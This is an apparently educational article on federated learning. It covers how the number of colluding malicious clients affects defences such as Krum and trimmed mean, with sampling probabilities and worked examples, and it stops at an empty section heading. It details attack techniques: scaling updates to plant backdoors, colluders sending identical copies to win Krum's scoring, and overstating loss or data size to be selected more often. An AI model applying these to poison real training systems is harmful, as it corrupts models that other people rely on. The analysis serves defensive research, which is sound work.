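# How the number of colluding adversaries affects defences in federated learning

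## Federated training, poisoned updates and the three counts of adversaries

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones, sensors or computers at different hospitals. A central server sends the current model to the participating devices (the *clients*), which train it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, and especially of the photos and typed messages that people would rather not upload.

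The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client computed its *update*, the change to the model that it sends. An honest client follows the protocol. An *adversary* sends whatever update serves an attack, and *colluding* adversaries coordinate what they send, usually because one person controls them all. McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but left them out of their study. Later researchers designed ways of combining updates that limit what adversaries can do, but these work only up to some number of adversaries. The number of adversaries in the whole system, the number in a single round and the number that the defence allows for are different quantities, but papers often use the same letter for all three.

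### One training round

Write N for the number of clients in the system and K for the number that take part in one round. Round t then runs as follows:

1. The server samples K of the N clients at random and sends them the current global model, G_t.
2. Each sampled client trains that model on its own data, typically for a few passes, and arrives at a local model L_i.
3. The client sends back its update, u_i = L_i − G_t.
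4. The server combines the K updates into one and adds the result to G_t, which gives the next global model.

K is usually much smaller than N. Phones typically join only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding clients to a round. Their algorithm, federated averaging, averages the clients' updates in step 4, weighting each by how much data the client holds. If all clients hold the same amount, the next model is G_t + (u_1 + … + u_K)/K.

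Nothing in a mean limits the pull of a single term. Take ten clients and one parameter. Nine honest clients each send +1, the adversary wants the parameter to move by −5, and so it sends −59:

(9 × 1 − 59) / 10 = −5

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: one adversary can force any result on any weighted sum that gives every client a non-zero weight. The server could set the adversary's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client was the adversary. The proof lets the adversary see the honest updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an adversary who can't see them can still come close. Honest updates roughly cancel once the model is near convergence, so multiplying the desired change by K is about enough. Without the multiplication, the adversary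 moves a ten-client mean by only a tenth of what it wants, and later honest rounds soon undo the change.

Several adversaries in the same round can divide the scaling factor among themselves. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022) modelled collusion this way in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*. With ten clients, a lone adversary scales its update by 10, two adversaries scale theirs by 5 each, and three by about 3.3. The combined effect on the mean stays the same, but each update becomes less conspicuous.

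### Spoiling the model or planting a backdoor

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes availability attacks, which lower the global model's accuracy on inputs in general, from attacks that change its output only on chosen inputs. Many papers call availability attacks untargeted or Byzantine. In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may send anything. The best-known attack on chosen inputs is the backdoor, which makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a trigger. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the trigger was a racing stripe, and the global model labelled striped cars as birds but kept its accuracy on everything else. Researchers measure such an attack by its *backdoor accuracy*, the share of trigger inputs that the global model classifies as the attacker wants.

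An availability attack shows up in any ordinary accuracy test and, according to NIST, usually requires a large percentage of the clients to be compromised. A backdoor can require very few, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) attributes to its narrower aim. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that eight adversaries were enough for a backdoor accuracy of 50% in a next-word predictor with 80,000 clients and plain averaging. However, NIST notes that most backdoors disappear unless the compromised clients regularly take part in training rounds.

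How much protection a proven guarantee gives also depends on the attacker's goal. The classic robust rules come with proofs that training converges despite adversaries, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that a model can converge and still contain a backdoor. They count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high after even a single round.

### What a defence has to work with

At the end of a round, the server holds K updates, each a list of numbers, and nothing marks the ones that came from adversaries. The usual defence is an *aggregation rule*, a function that combines the K updates into one and can counter adversaries only by comparing the updates with each other. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, prevents this comparison because it reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Other designs give the server extra evidence, such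 as Kim and colleagues' method, which runs test images through each client's model and compares the predictions.

An obvious way to compare updates is to keep the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one adversary, but Blanchard and colleagues showed how two colluding adversaries can defeat it. Suppose that eight honest clients send 1, one adversary sends 892 and its partner sends 100. The mean of all ten values is 100. Since the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the values, the rule picks the partner's update.

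Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by how close it is to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the best score. Multi-Krum averages the m best-scoring updates. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the submitted values for each parameter, drops an equal share at the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. All four rules need a majority of the updates in a round to be honest, and Krum needs slightly more, since it requires at least 2f + 3 updates to tolerate f adversaries.

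### Three counts under one letter

Let b be the number of adversaries in the whole system, b_t the number that the server samples in round t, and f the number per round that the operator sets the defence to tolerate. b_t varies from round to round, while b stays fixed unless the attacker gains or loses clients. The operator has to choose f without knowing b or b_t.

Kim and colleagues simulated a system with 50 clients, ten of them sampled per round, and up to three adversaries. At b = 3, the adversaries are 6% of the clients, but a given round may include none of them or all three, so their share of a round ranges from 0 to 30%. An operator using Krum can set f no higher than 3, because f = 4 would require eleven updates and each round has only ten.

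Kim and colleagues define b as the number of adversaries in the system, but they also use it for the number present in one round and in Krum's size requirement. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these counts.

| Count | Symbol | In the 50-client system | Allouah and colleagues write | Kim and colleagues write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries in the whole system | b | 3 | b | b |
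| Adversaries sampled in round t | b_t | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | the size of the set B̂_t | b |
| Adversaries per round that the defence tolerates | f | at most 3 under Krum | b̂ | b |

The habit of using one letter has an innocent origin. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues studied settings in which every machine takes part in every round, so b and b_t are the same number and f only has to match it. Once the server samples clients, they come apart. (The letter K is no safer. It stands for all the clients in the paper by McMahan and colleagues and for the number of local training steps in the one by Allouah and colleagues.)

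This makes some experimental set-ups hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues give Multi-Krum the number of adversaries, b, in advance and have it keep K − b updates. If b counts adversaries in the whole system, as their definition suggests, at b = 3 Multi-Krum discards three of the ten updates in every round, and in a round without adversaries all three come from honest clients. If b counts only the adversaries in the current round, the simulated server is using information that no real server could have.

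Allouah and colleagues connect the counts with the condition that b_t must not exceed f in any round of training. A single round that breaks this condition can give the adversaries control of the rule's output, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the 50-client system, f = 3 always meets the condition because there are only three adversaries. With 30 adversaries among 500 clients, the share is still 6%, but ten sampled clients could include more than three adversaries, and Krum cannot use a higher f with ten updates. Whether the condition is certain to hold therefore depends on N and K as well as the percentage of adversaries in the system.

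### Sampled or kept

An adversary can influence the global model in a given round only if the server samples it and the defence keeps its update. The literature uses "selected" for both steps. Blanchard and colleagues write that Krum selects a vector, meaning that the rule keeps it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that an attacker with more clients has more chances to be selected, meaning sampled. Elsewhere they call the rule "Krum sampling", although it does no sampling. Kim and colleagues use the same letter, S, for the set of clients that the server samples and the set of updates that Multi-Krum keeps.

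Suppose that clients 1, 2 and 3 are the adversaries in the 50-client system, and that the server samples clients 1 and 2 together with eight honest ones. Then b_t = 2. Multi-Krum with f = 3 discards three updates, perhaps those of client 1 and of two honest clients, and averages the other seven. The server has sampled client 1 without keeping its update, has sampled client 2 and kept its update, and has not heard from client 3 at all. Only client 2 has touched the model. (The median and the trimmed mean work parameter by parameter and may use some of a client's values and not others, so "kept" in the sense of a whole update applies only to Krum and Multi-Krum.)

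With more adversaries in the system, the server is more likely to sample one, whatever the defence. The defence may also be more likely to keep an adversary's update, depending on its rule and on how similar the honest updates are to each other.

### Why honest updates can look unusual

The original proofs assume that honest updates closely resemble each other. Blanchard and colleagues treat them as independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the data on every machine. Federated clients rarely fit this description. McMahan and colleagues define the setting partly by the fact that one user's data do not represent the population. Such data are *heterogeneous*, or non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed). In their survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) describe four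 ways clients can differ. Clients may hold the classes in different proportions, have different-looking inputs for the same class, attach different labels to similar inputs, or hold far more or less data than others.

Training moves each client's copy of the model towards parameters that suit that client's data, so the copies diverge over several local steps. For example, ten clients might each send an update to one parameter. Seven honest clients send +1, an eighth honest client, whose owner writes in another language, sends −3, and two adversaries send −1 each. The mean is 0.2. The eighth client's update is 3.2 from the mean, while the adversaries' updates are only 1.2 from it, so a filter that removed the most distant update would remove an honest one.

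In this example, the model loses what it could have learned from the eighth client, and the adversaries become harder to detect. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the loss of accuracy from filtering out honest clients a "robustness tax", and it occurs even when nobody attacks. Krum, for example, discards a fixed number of updates whether or not any of them is malicious. *ProDiGy* (2025) attributes the weakness of existing defences to heterogeneous data, which makes honest updates differ more from one another and adversarial ones increasingly hard to distinguish from them. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), an adversarial update can have plausible values, distances and directions and still degrade the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think this difficulty is inherent to federated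 learning, because its purpose is to benefit from diverse data and the server therefore has to accept updates that diverge.

Sources disagree about how much this undermines the rules. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a suitable rule still converges on heterogeneous data, up to an error that more rounds do not remove. They measure heterogeneity as the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient (the direction in which its own loss rises fastest) and the mean of the honest gradients. The error grows with the heterogeneity multiplied by f/K, so tolerating more adversaries adds more error when honest clients differ more. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the robustness of the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum on heterogeneous data as unclear, which seems too pessimistic about the theory.

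Experimenters usually create heterogeneity artificially, by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's concentration parameter make the clients' data more lopsided. Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used a value of 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A defence that withstands a given number of adversaries at that setting may fail against the same number when the clients' data are more lopsided.

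## How often adversaries are sampled into a round

If the server samples clients uniformly at random, the distribution of b_t depends only on N, K and b and can be derived by counting alone.

### The distribution of b_t

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The server can pick its K clients in C(N, K) ways, and under uniform sampling all of these groups are equally likely. A group with exactly x adversaries combines x of the b adversaries with K − x of the N − b honest clients, and there are C(b, x) × C(N − b, K − x) such groups. Therefore

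P(b_t = x) = C(b, x) × C(N − b, K − x) / C(N, K)

The number of adversaries in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) noted in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. This differs from the binomial distribution because the server can't draw the same client twice in one round. The two are almost the same when the total number of clients, N, is much larger than the number sampled per round, K.

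*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the example of 100 clients, five of them adversaries, with 20 sampled per round. The chance that a round includes at least one adversary is 68%, and the same calculation gives 26% for two or more.

### Appearances and meetings

The expected number of adversaries in a round is Kb/N, because each of the b adversaries has a K/N chance of being sampled, so it grows in proportion to b. The chance of at least one adversary rises more and more slowly as b grows, because a new adversary makes no difference to it in rounds that already have one. The chance of two or more is zero when b = 1 and at first rises faster than b.

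In the 50-client system with ten clients sampled per round, the figures over 300 rounds are as follows.

| b | Expected adversaries per round | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.037 | 109 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.496 | 0.098 | 149 | 29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.689 | 0.258 | 207 | 77 |
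| 10 | 2.0 | 0.917 | 0.651 | 275 | 195 |

For b = 3, the chance that all three adversaries miss a round is (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.504, so the chance that at least one is sampled is 0.496. Going from one adversary to three triples the number of adversarial updates that reach the server, from 60 to 180, but the number of rounds with an adversary grows only by a factor of about 2.5, because some rounds include more than one.

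Meetings become more frequent quickly as b grows because they depend on the number of pairs of adversaries. Each pair has a (10/50) × (9/49) = 0.037 chance of being sampled together into a given round. Two adversaries make one pair, three make three and ten make 45, so while meetings are rare, their probability is roughly proportional to b(b − 1)/2. Going from two adversaries to three increases b by half but raises the number of rounds with a meeting from 11 to 29.

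A single training run can differ noticeably from these averages. With three adversaries, the number of rounds with a meeting has a standard deviation of about five. All three meet in only 1.8 rounds on average, and about one run in six has no such round. An experimenter who runs the simulation once per setting may therefore mistake chance variation in sampling for an effect of b.

In a larger system with the same 6% share of adversaries, 30 among 500 clients, the expected number per round is still 0.6, but the chance of two or more is 0.116 instead of 0.098.

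### Rounds that exceed the tolerance

Krum with ten updates can tolerate at most three adversaries. With 30 adversaries among 500 clients, the chance that a round has four or more is 0.17%, which sounds negligible, but training takes many rounds. If q is the chance of exceeding the tolerance in one round, the chance that it happens at least once in T independent rounds is

1 − (1 − q)^T

Maric and Abbas (2026) use this formula in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* and note that it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, for any q above zero. In the 500-client example, it gives 41% after 300 rounds and 82% after 1,000. They add that exceeding the tolerance does not guarantee that the attack succeeds.

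A small error in the threshold can greatly change the estimated risk. *FedVal* (2023) estimates the chance that more than 40% of 30 sampled clients are malicious when 10% of all clients are, but the calculation in its text starts from nine malicious clients, which is 30%. The chance of sampling at least nine is 0.2% per round, and the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is 87%. For 13 clients, the first number above 40%, these chances fall to about 0.0002% and 0.2%. A defence that really tolerates 40% would therefore be much safer than this calculation suggests.

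Allouah and colleagues ask how many clients the server must sample per round to stay within the tolerance throughout training. They begin with the extreme case in which the server samples one client per round (K = 1). An adversary has full control of any round in which it is sampled, so training is safe only if the server never samples one. With b adversaries among N clients, the chance of this over T rounds is (1 − b/N)^T. Even with one adversary among 50 clients, it is only 0.2% over 300 rounds.

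For larger samples, they prove that b_t stays within f in all T rounds with probability at least p if f/K lies between b/N and 1/2 and

K ≥ min{ N, ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f/K, b/N) }

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

D(α, β) is zero when α = β and grows as they separate. The condition can be reconstructed from a standard bound on the hypergeometric tail, which puts the chance of f or more adversaries in one round at no more than e^(−K × D(f/K, b/N)). The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is at most T times as large. Requiring T times the bound to be at most 1 − p, and solving for K, gives the condition.

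It is awkward to use because K appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues therefore also give a threshold above which a suitable f always exists:

K_th = ⌈ ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, b/N) ⌉ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 150 clients, 15 of them adversaries, D(1/2, 0.1) is 0.511. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the logarithm is 12.21, the quotient is 23.9, and the threshold is 26 clients. For 1,500 rounds it is 29. Training three times as long requires only three more clients per round, because T enters through its logarithm.

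The share of adversaries has a far larger effect. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Adversaries among all clients | D(1/2, b/N) | Threshold from the formula | Clients to sample if N = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.511 | 26 | 26 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 57 | 57 |
| 30% | 0.087 | 143 | 143 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 601 | 150 |

When b/N is close to one half, D(1/2, b/N) is approximately 2(1/2 − b/N)², so halving the distance to one half multiplies the threshold by about four. Going from 30% to 40% adversaries halves that distance. At 40%, the server in a system of 150 clients would have to include everyone in every round, which removes the randomness altogether. The size of the system matters only because it caps the threshold, so the threshold for 10% adversaries remains 26 even with a million clients.

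Sampling the threshold number of clients is sufficient, but smaller samples can also be safe. For three adversaries among 50 clients and 300 rounds, the formula gives 18 clients per round. Yet a sample of ten with f = 3 can never exceed the tolerance, because there are only three adversaries. An experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows a similar gap. They trained a handwriting classifier for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them adversaries, and set f to half the sample. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, whereas the formula gives 57.

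The exact hypergeometric distribution agrees better with the experiment. No rule of this kind can tolerate a round in which half or more of the updates are adversarial. With ten sampled clients, about 14 rounds in 500 are like this. The chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 43% with 20 clients and about 1.3% with 30. An operator who has an upper limit for b can calculate these probabilities directly and might sample about half as many clients as the formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues regard the experiment as confirming their lower bound on the sample size. They prove that below this bound, the chance of staying within the tolerance in every round is less than p. But with these numbers and p = 0.99, the bound covers only samples of three clients or fewer, so the experiment barely tests it.

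Even when the sampled adversaries stay within the tolerance f, the error they cause grows with f/K, the tolerated share of the sample. In the runs with 15 adversaries among 150 clients, Allouah and colleagues set f to 11 of 26 sampled clients, and to 13 of 29 in the longer runs. The defence thus allows for more than 40% adversaries when the system has 10%. Larger samples reduce the error because they allow f/K to fall towards b/N, the share of adversaries among all clients. This improvement levels off at a second threshold, which is 186 clients for 20% adversaries, 500 rounds and p = 0.99. In a system of 1,000 clients, sampling about a fifth of them therefore gives an error of the best possible order. Without adversaries, by contrast, sampling more clients keeps reducing the leading error term.

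Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) object in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that samples of this size require too much communication. In their method, the server stores the latest momentum (a running average of gradients) from every client and applies the aggregation rule to all of them, including those from clients it did not sample. Adversaries therefore make up b/N of the rule's inputs, whichever clients are sampled. In their experiments with 20% adversaries and a tenth of the clients participating, the method achieved the best accuracy, even where existing methods failed. However, the server has to store one vector per client, and the stored vectors are a good substitute for fresh ones only if they aren't too old. They would be too old in a system where most clients take part once or never.

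A defence can limit the damage from a bad round instead of trying to avoid such rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) presents a method that clips the differences between gradients so that training survives a round with an adversarial majority. Allouah and colleagues object that this method relies on occasional rounds in which all clients participate.

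### When the server prefers some clients

All these figures assume that every client has the same chance of being in a round. Most schemes sample at random, according to Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila (2023) in *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning*, but many newer ones favour clients that are fast, well connected or likely to improve the model. Clients themselves supply much of the information used to select them, so an adversary can lie about it.

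Even without such preferences, clients differ in how often they are available. Maric and Abbas give a formula for the expected share of adversaries among participants when adversaries take part with probability a_B and honest clients with probability a_H:

b × a_B / (b × a_B + (N − b) × a_H)

If the three adversaries in the 50-client system are always online and each honest phone is available a tenth of the time, adversaries make up about 3/(3 + 4.7), or 39%, of the available clients. The defence has to handle that share even though adversaries are only 6% of all clients. An attacker who runs clients on a server instead of on phones would get this advantage without any deception.

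Adversaries can gain a smaller advantage by responding quickly. The experiments in *Oort* (2020), which introduced a widely used selection method, follow a common practice for avoiding delays, in which the server invites 1.3 times as many clients as it needs and uses the first K that finish. An adversary that sends a prepared update without training would nearly always finish in time, which raises its chance of being included from K/N to 1.3K/N. Gouissem and colleagues also describe a method in which each device decides whether its own contribution is large enough to take part, so an adversary could take part in every round.

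Preferring clients with a high loss is riskier. A high loss means that the model performs poorly on a client's data, so training on that data may improve it. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes a scheme in which candidate clients report their loss on the current model and the server chooses those with the highest. An adversary that reports a very high loss gets into the round whenever it is a candidate. Suppose the server in the 50-client system draws 20 candidates at random and takes the ten with the highest reported loss. If three adversaries lie about their loss, at least one is selected in 79% of rounds, compared with 50% under random selection, and two or more are selected in about 105 of 300 rounds, compared with 29. If the server asks all 50 clients for their loss, all three adversaries are in every round.

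*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), a defence against poisoning, chooses clients this way too. It also uses the average reported loss to judge the previous round, and returns to an earlier model if the loss has risen too much. This limits lying somewhat, because an extreme reported loss could trigger a return, but an adversary who wants to stall training might want to trigger one.

In *Oort*, the server scores each client by multiplying its number of samples by the root mean square of their losses, and reduces the score if the client is slow. According to the paper, corrupted clients may "report arbitrarily high training loss intentionally". To counter this, the server caps scores, for example at the 95th percentile, draws at random among the high-scoring clients, and stops favouring a client once it has chosen it more than ten times.

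The limit of about ten rounds per client protects small systems better than large ones. In one *Oort* dataset, with 14,477 clients, uniform sampling of 100 clients per round would select each client about 3.5 times in 500 rounds, so a successful liar could appear nearly three times as often as an honest client. In the largest dataset, with 1.66 million clients, uniform sampling would select each client 0.03 times on average, so a liar could appear more than 300 times as often. Both ratios are upper bounds, because capping the scores leaves the liar competing with all the honest clients near the top.

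The experiments on this point used bad data, not deliberate attacks. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, added heavy noise to the images of six of 30 clients and had the server choose ten clients per round. With *Oort*'s loss-based score, the server consistently favoured the noisy clients, which random selection did not, and accuracy suffered. The tests in *Oort* look more reassuring, as the method still outperformed random selection at every level of corruption when some clients had flipped labels. In both cases the clients reported their true losses, which were high because their data were bad. A client that lies could do better than these, because it can choose the loss it reports and the update it sends separately.

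Wilhelm and colleagues' remedy would not stop such a client either. The server scores each client once, at the start, by the size of its gradients, and keeps only clients that score at least half the highest score. This worked against noise, but if clients report their own scores, colluding adversaries could all report the same enormous value and exclude every honest client.

Overstating data size can increase both a malicious client's weight in the average and its chance of being sampled. In *UA-FedRec* (2022), an attack on news recommendation, malicious clients overstate how many samples they have so that the server gives their updates more weight once they have been sampled. To look plausible, they claim no more than four standard deviations above the mean. On one of the datasets this allows a claim of 15 samples, compared with an average of about three. Under a selection score like *Oort*'s,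 which is proportional to the number of samples, the same lie would also raise the client's score by a factor of up to five, as long as the score stayed below the cap.

*Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited* studies client selection in wireless networks and describes two attacks, one that keeps a chosen honest client out of the rounds and one that raises a colluding client's chance of being selected. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to seem more appealing, but its example, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, filters updates only after sampling.

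### Experiments that fix the schedule

Many backdoor experiments do not sample adversaries at random. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two set-ups in recent work. In a fixed-pool experiment, a constant share of the clients is malicious and the server samples as usual. In a fixed-frequency experiment, one malicious client takes part every n-th round, regardless of how many adversaries the system has.

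Sun and colleagues compared random sampling of adversaries with a fixed schedule, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. They matched the average number of adversaries, so 3.3% malicious clients under random sampling corresponded to one adversary in every round on the fixed schedule, and 0.33% to one in every tenth round. The results were similar, though attacks on the fixed schedule were slightly more effective. In both set-ups, the backdoor's success depended largely on the share of adversaries and declined when that share fell below 1%.

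The fixed schedule's slight advantage is consistent with the distribution of b_t. With 3.3% adversaries and random sampling, about 36% of rounds have no adversary, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Sun and colleagues assume that adversaries sampled in the same round divide one scaled update evenly, so a second adversary does not strengthen the attack on an undefended mean, while rounds without adversaries give honest clients time to undo the backdoor. The fixed schedule at 3.3% places exactly one adversary in every round. At 0.33%, random sampling selects two or more adversaries in fewer than one round in 200, and the two set-ups differ mainly in how regular the attacks are.

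*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) argues that fixed schedules reduce variance and make methods easier to compare. It considers them a fair approximation of random sampling if a round has at most one adversary and adversaries are a small part of the system. The wait for the next adversary then follows a geometric distribution, and the fixed interval represents the average wait. These conditions fail in the 50-client system with three adversaries, where about a fifth of the rounds with an adversary have more than one. Even where the conditions hold, some waits are much longer than the average. If an adversary appears in a tenth of rounds on average, about 4% of the waits last longer than 30 rounds, and a backdoor may fade in that time.

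A fixed schedule can also imply far more adversaries than the experiment seems to include. The persistent attack in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) has at least one malicious client in every round, assuming the adversary controls enough clients for the server always to choose one. In the 50-client system, an attacker would need 28 clients, more than half, to have a 99% chance of being present in 100 consecutive rounds. In a very large system with 100 clients per round, about 9% of all clients would be enough, but that could still be thousands of clients.

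The effect of sampling frequency depends on the attack. *Venomancer* (2024) reports backdoor accuracy for attacks in every round and in every second, fifth and tenth round. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell from 99.8% with an attack in every round to 96.5% with one in every tenth, and it fell by less than seven percentage points on the other three image datasets. For an attack like this, attacking more often adds little, so as far as sampling is concerned, the first few adversaries matter much more than later ones.

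Irregular participation was a greater obstacle in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), which attacked in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. This is one round in five, the same rate as for a single adversary in the 50-client system. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, the baseline attack kept a backdoor accuracy of only 25% after the attack ended, while an attack that anticipated how later honest updates would change the model kept about 65%.

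## When Krum and Multi-Krum keep an adversary's update

Once the server has sampled an adversary, Krum or Multi-Krum keeps or discards its update based only on its distances to the other updates. Both rules favour updates that have many close neighbours. Honest clients with similar data tend to send updates that are close together, but so do adversaries that have agreed on what to send.

### How the rules score an update

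With K updates in a round and a tolerance of f adversaries, Krum has three steps:

1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update (the sum of the squared differences over all parameters).
2. Add up the K − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Keep the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

Multi-Krum uses the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring updates, usually with m = K − f. In the 50-client system, with ten sampled clients and f = 3, each score is the sum of five distances and m is seven.

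Ignoring the largest distances stops the two colluders in the earlier example, who sent 892 and 100 while eight honest clients sent 1. With f = 2, each score covers an update's six nearest neighbours. Every honest update is identical to seven others, so its score is zero.

Each update's score counts only its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves out f + 1 of the other updates. At most f of these can be adversarial, so at least one is honest. Any adversarial update among an honest update's nearest neighbours is therefore no farther from it than some other honest update is. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound how far a kept adversarial update can be from the honest ones.

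Requiring at least 2f + 3 updates ensures that an adversary's score depends on its distance to honest clients' updates, not only to those of its accomplices. With exactly 2f + 3 updates, a score has f + 1 terms and an adversary has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least two terms come from honest clients.

For Multi-Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum m times and removing the selected update each time. Their proof requires K − m > 2f + 2. With ten updates and f = 3, only m = 1 qualifies. The usual choice of m = K − f doesn't qualify for any K and f. They left the simpler version, which scores the updates once and takes the m best, as an open problem.

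### How copies lower each other's scores

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with one parameter. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22. Three adversaries each send −0.1. With nine updates and f = 3, each score sums four squared distances. For an adversary, two of these are zero, because the other adversaries sent the same value, and the remaining two are 0.1² and 0.12², so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the update 0. Krum therefore keeps −0.1, and the parameter moves in the opposite direction from the honest mean.

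Multi-Krum with m = 6 also fails here. It keeps all three adversaries and the three smallest honest values, and their average is −0.02.

Which update Krum selects depends on the number of adversaries. In the table below, the honest values stay the same and f equals the number of adversaries, so each score still has four terms.

| Adversaries sending −0.1 | Their score | Lowest honest score | Value that Krum keeps |
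|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2116 | 0.0868 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0820 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0244 | 0.0304 | −0.1 |

A lone adversary's update gets one of the worst (highest) scores. With two adversaries, Krum still rejects both of their updates, but they affect which honest update it keeps. Both are close to the 0 sent by one honest client, which lowers that client's score below those of the other honest clients. Krum therefore keeps the 0, which leaves the parameter unchanged.

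A simplified round gives a general formula. Suppose that all honest updates are at the same squared distance s² from one another. Let c adversaries, with c no larger than f, send copies of one update at squared distance r² from every honest one. Each copy has c − 1 neighbours at distance zero, and the other K − f − 1 − c terms of its score are r². If the copies are farther away than the honest updates are from each other, an honest score has K − f − 2 terms of s². The copies win when

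(K − f − 1 − c) × r² < (K − f − 2) × s²

which means

r²/s² < (K − f − 2) / (K − f − 1 − c)

If r² is smaller than s², the copies win anyway. For two round sizes, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Updates K | Tolerance f | Copies c | Copies win if r²/s² is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 23 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 10 | 5 | 1.57 |
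| 23 | 10 | 10 | 5.50 |

The calculation assumes that honest updates are all equally far apart. In practice the distances vary, and under Krum a copy has to score lower than every honest update, so the copies usually have to be closer than the table suggests. Multi-Krum is easier to get past, because an adversary's update only has to avoid being among the f with the highest scores.

A lone adversary gains nothing from the formula, so its update has to be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Ten copies among 23 updates can be more than twice as far away, because the threshold for squared distance is 5.5, and its square root is about 2.3. In large rounds, the threshold depends mainly on the share of adversaries. If f and c are both 10% of the round, it is about 1.13, and at 30% it is 1.75. It becomes very large only when adversaries make up close to half of the round. With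 K = 2f + 3 and c = f, it equals (f + 1)/2, which grows without limit as the round grows.

Xie and colleagues prove a theorem about this extreme case. All f adversaries send −ε times the honest mean, where ε is a small positive number, so Krum reverses the direction of training if it keeps one of them. A copy's score has only two non-zero terms however many clients take part, while an honest update's score has K − f − 2. In a large enough round, the copies therefore win. The theorem assumes that no honest update is farther from the honest mean than the length of that mean. It also assumes that any two honest updates are at least ε times that length apart. Krum then keeps a copy whenever the number of honest clients is greater than

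2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

This means at least 21 honest clients and 18 adversaries for ε = 1, and at least 885 honest clients and 882 adversaries for ε = 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the nine-client example shows.

Xie and colleagues tested the same attack with 25 machines, 11 of them adversarial, which is the most that Krum allows. The machines trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. Krum failed when ε was small and even when ε was 1, but it withstood the attack when ε was large enough. According to Xie and colleagues, this explains why the original experiments with Krum did not reveal the weakness. The attackers in those experiments sent the opposite of the honest direction but scaled it to a large length, which made it easy to discard.

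### Why one update near the honest mean can win

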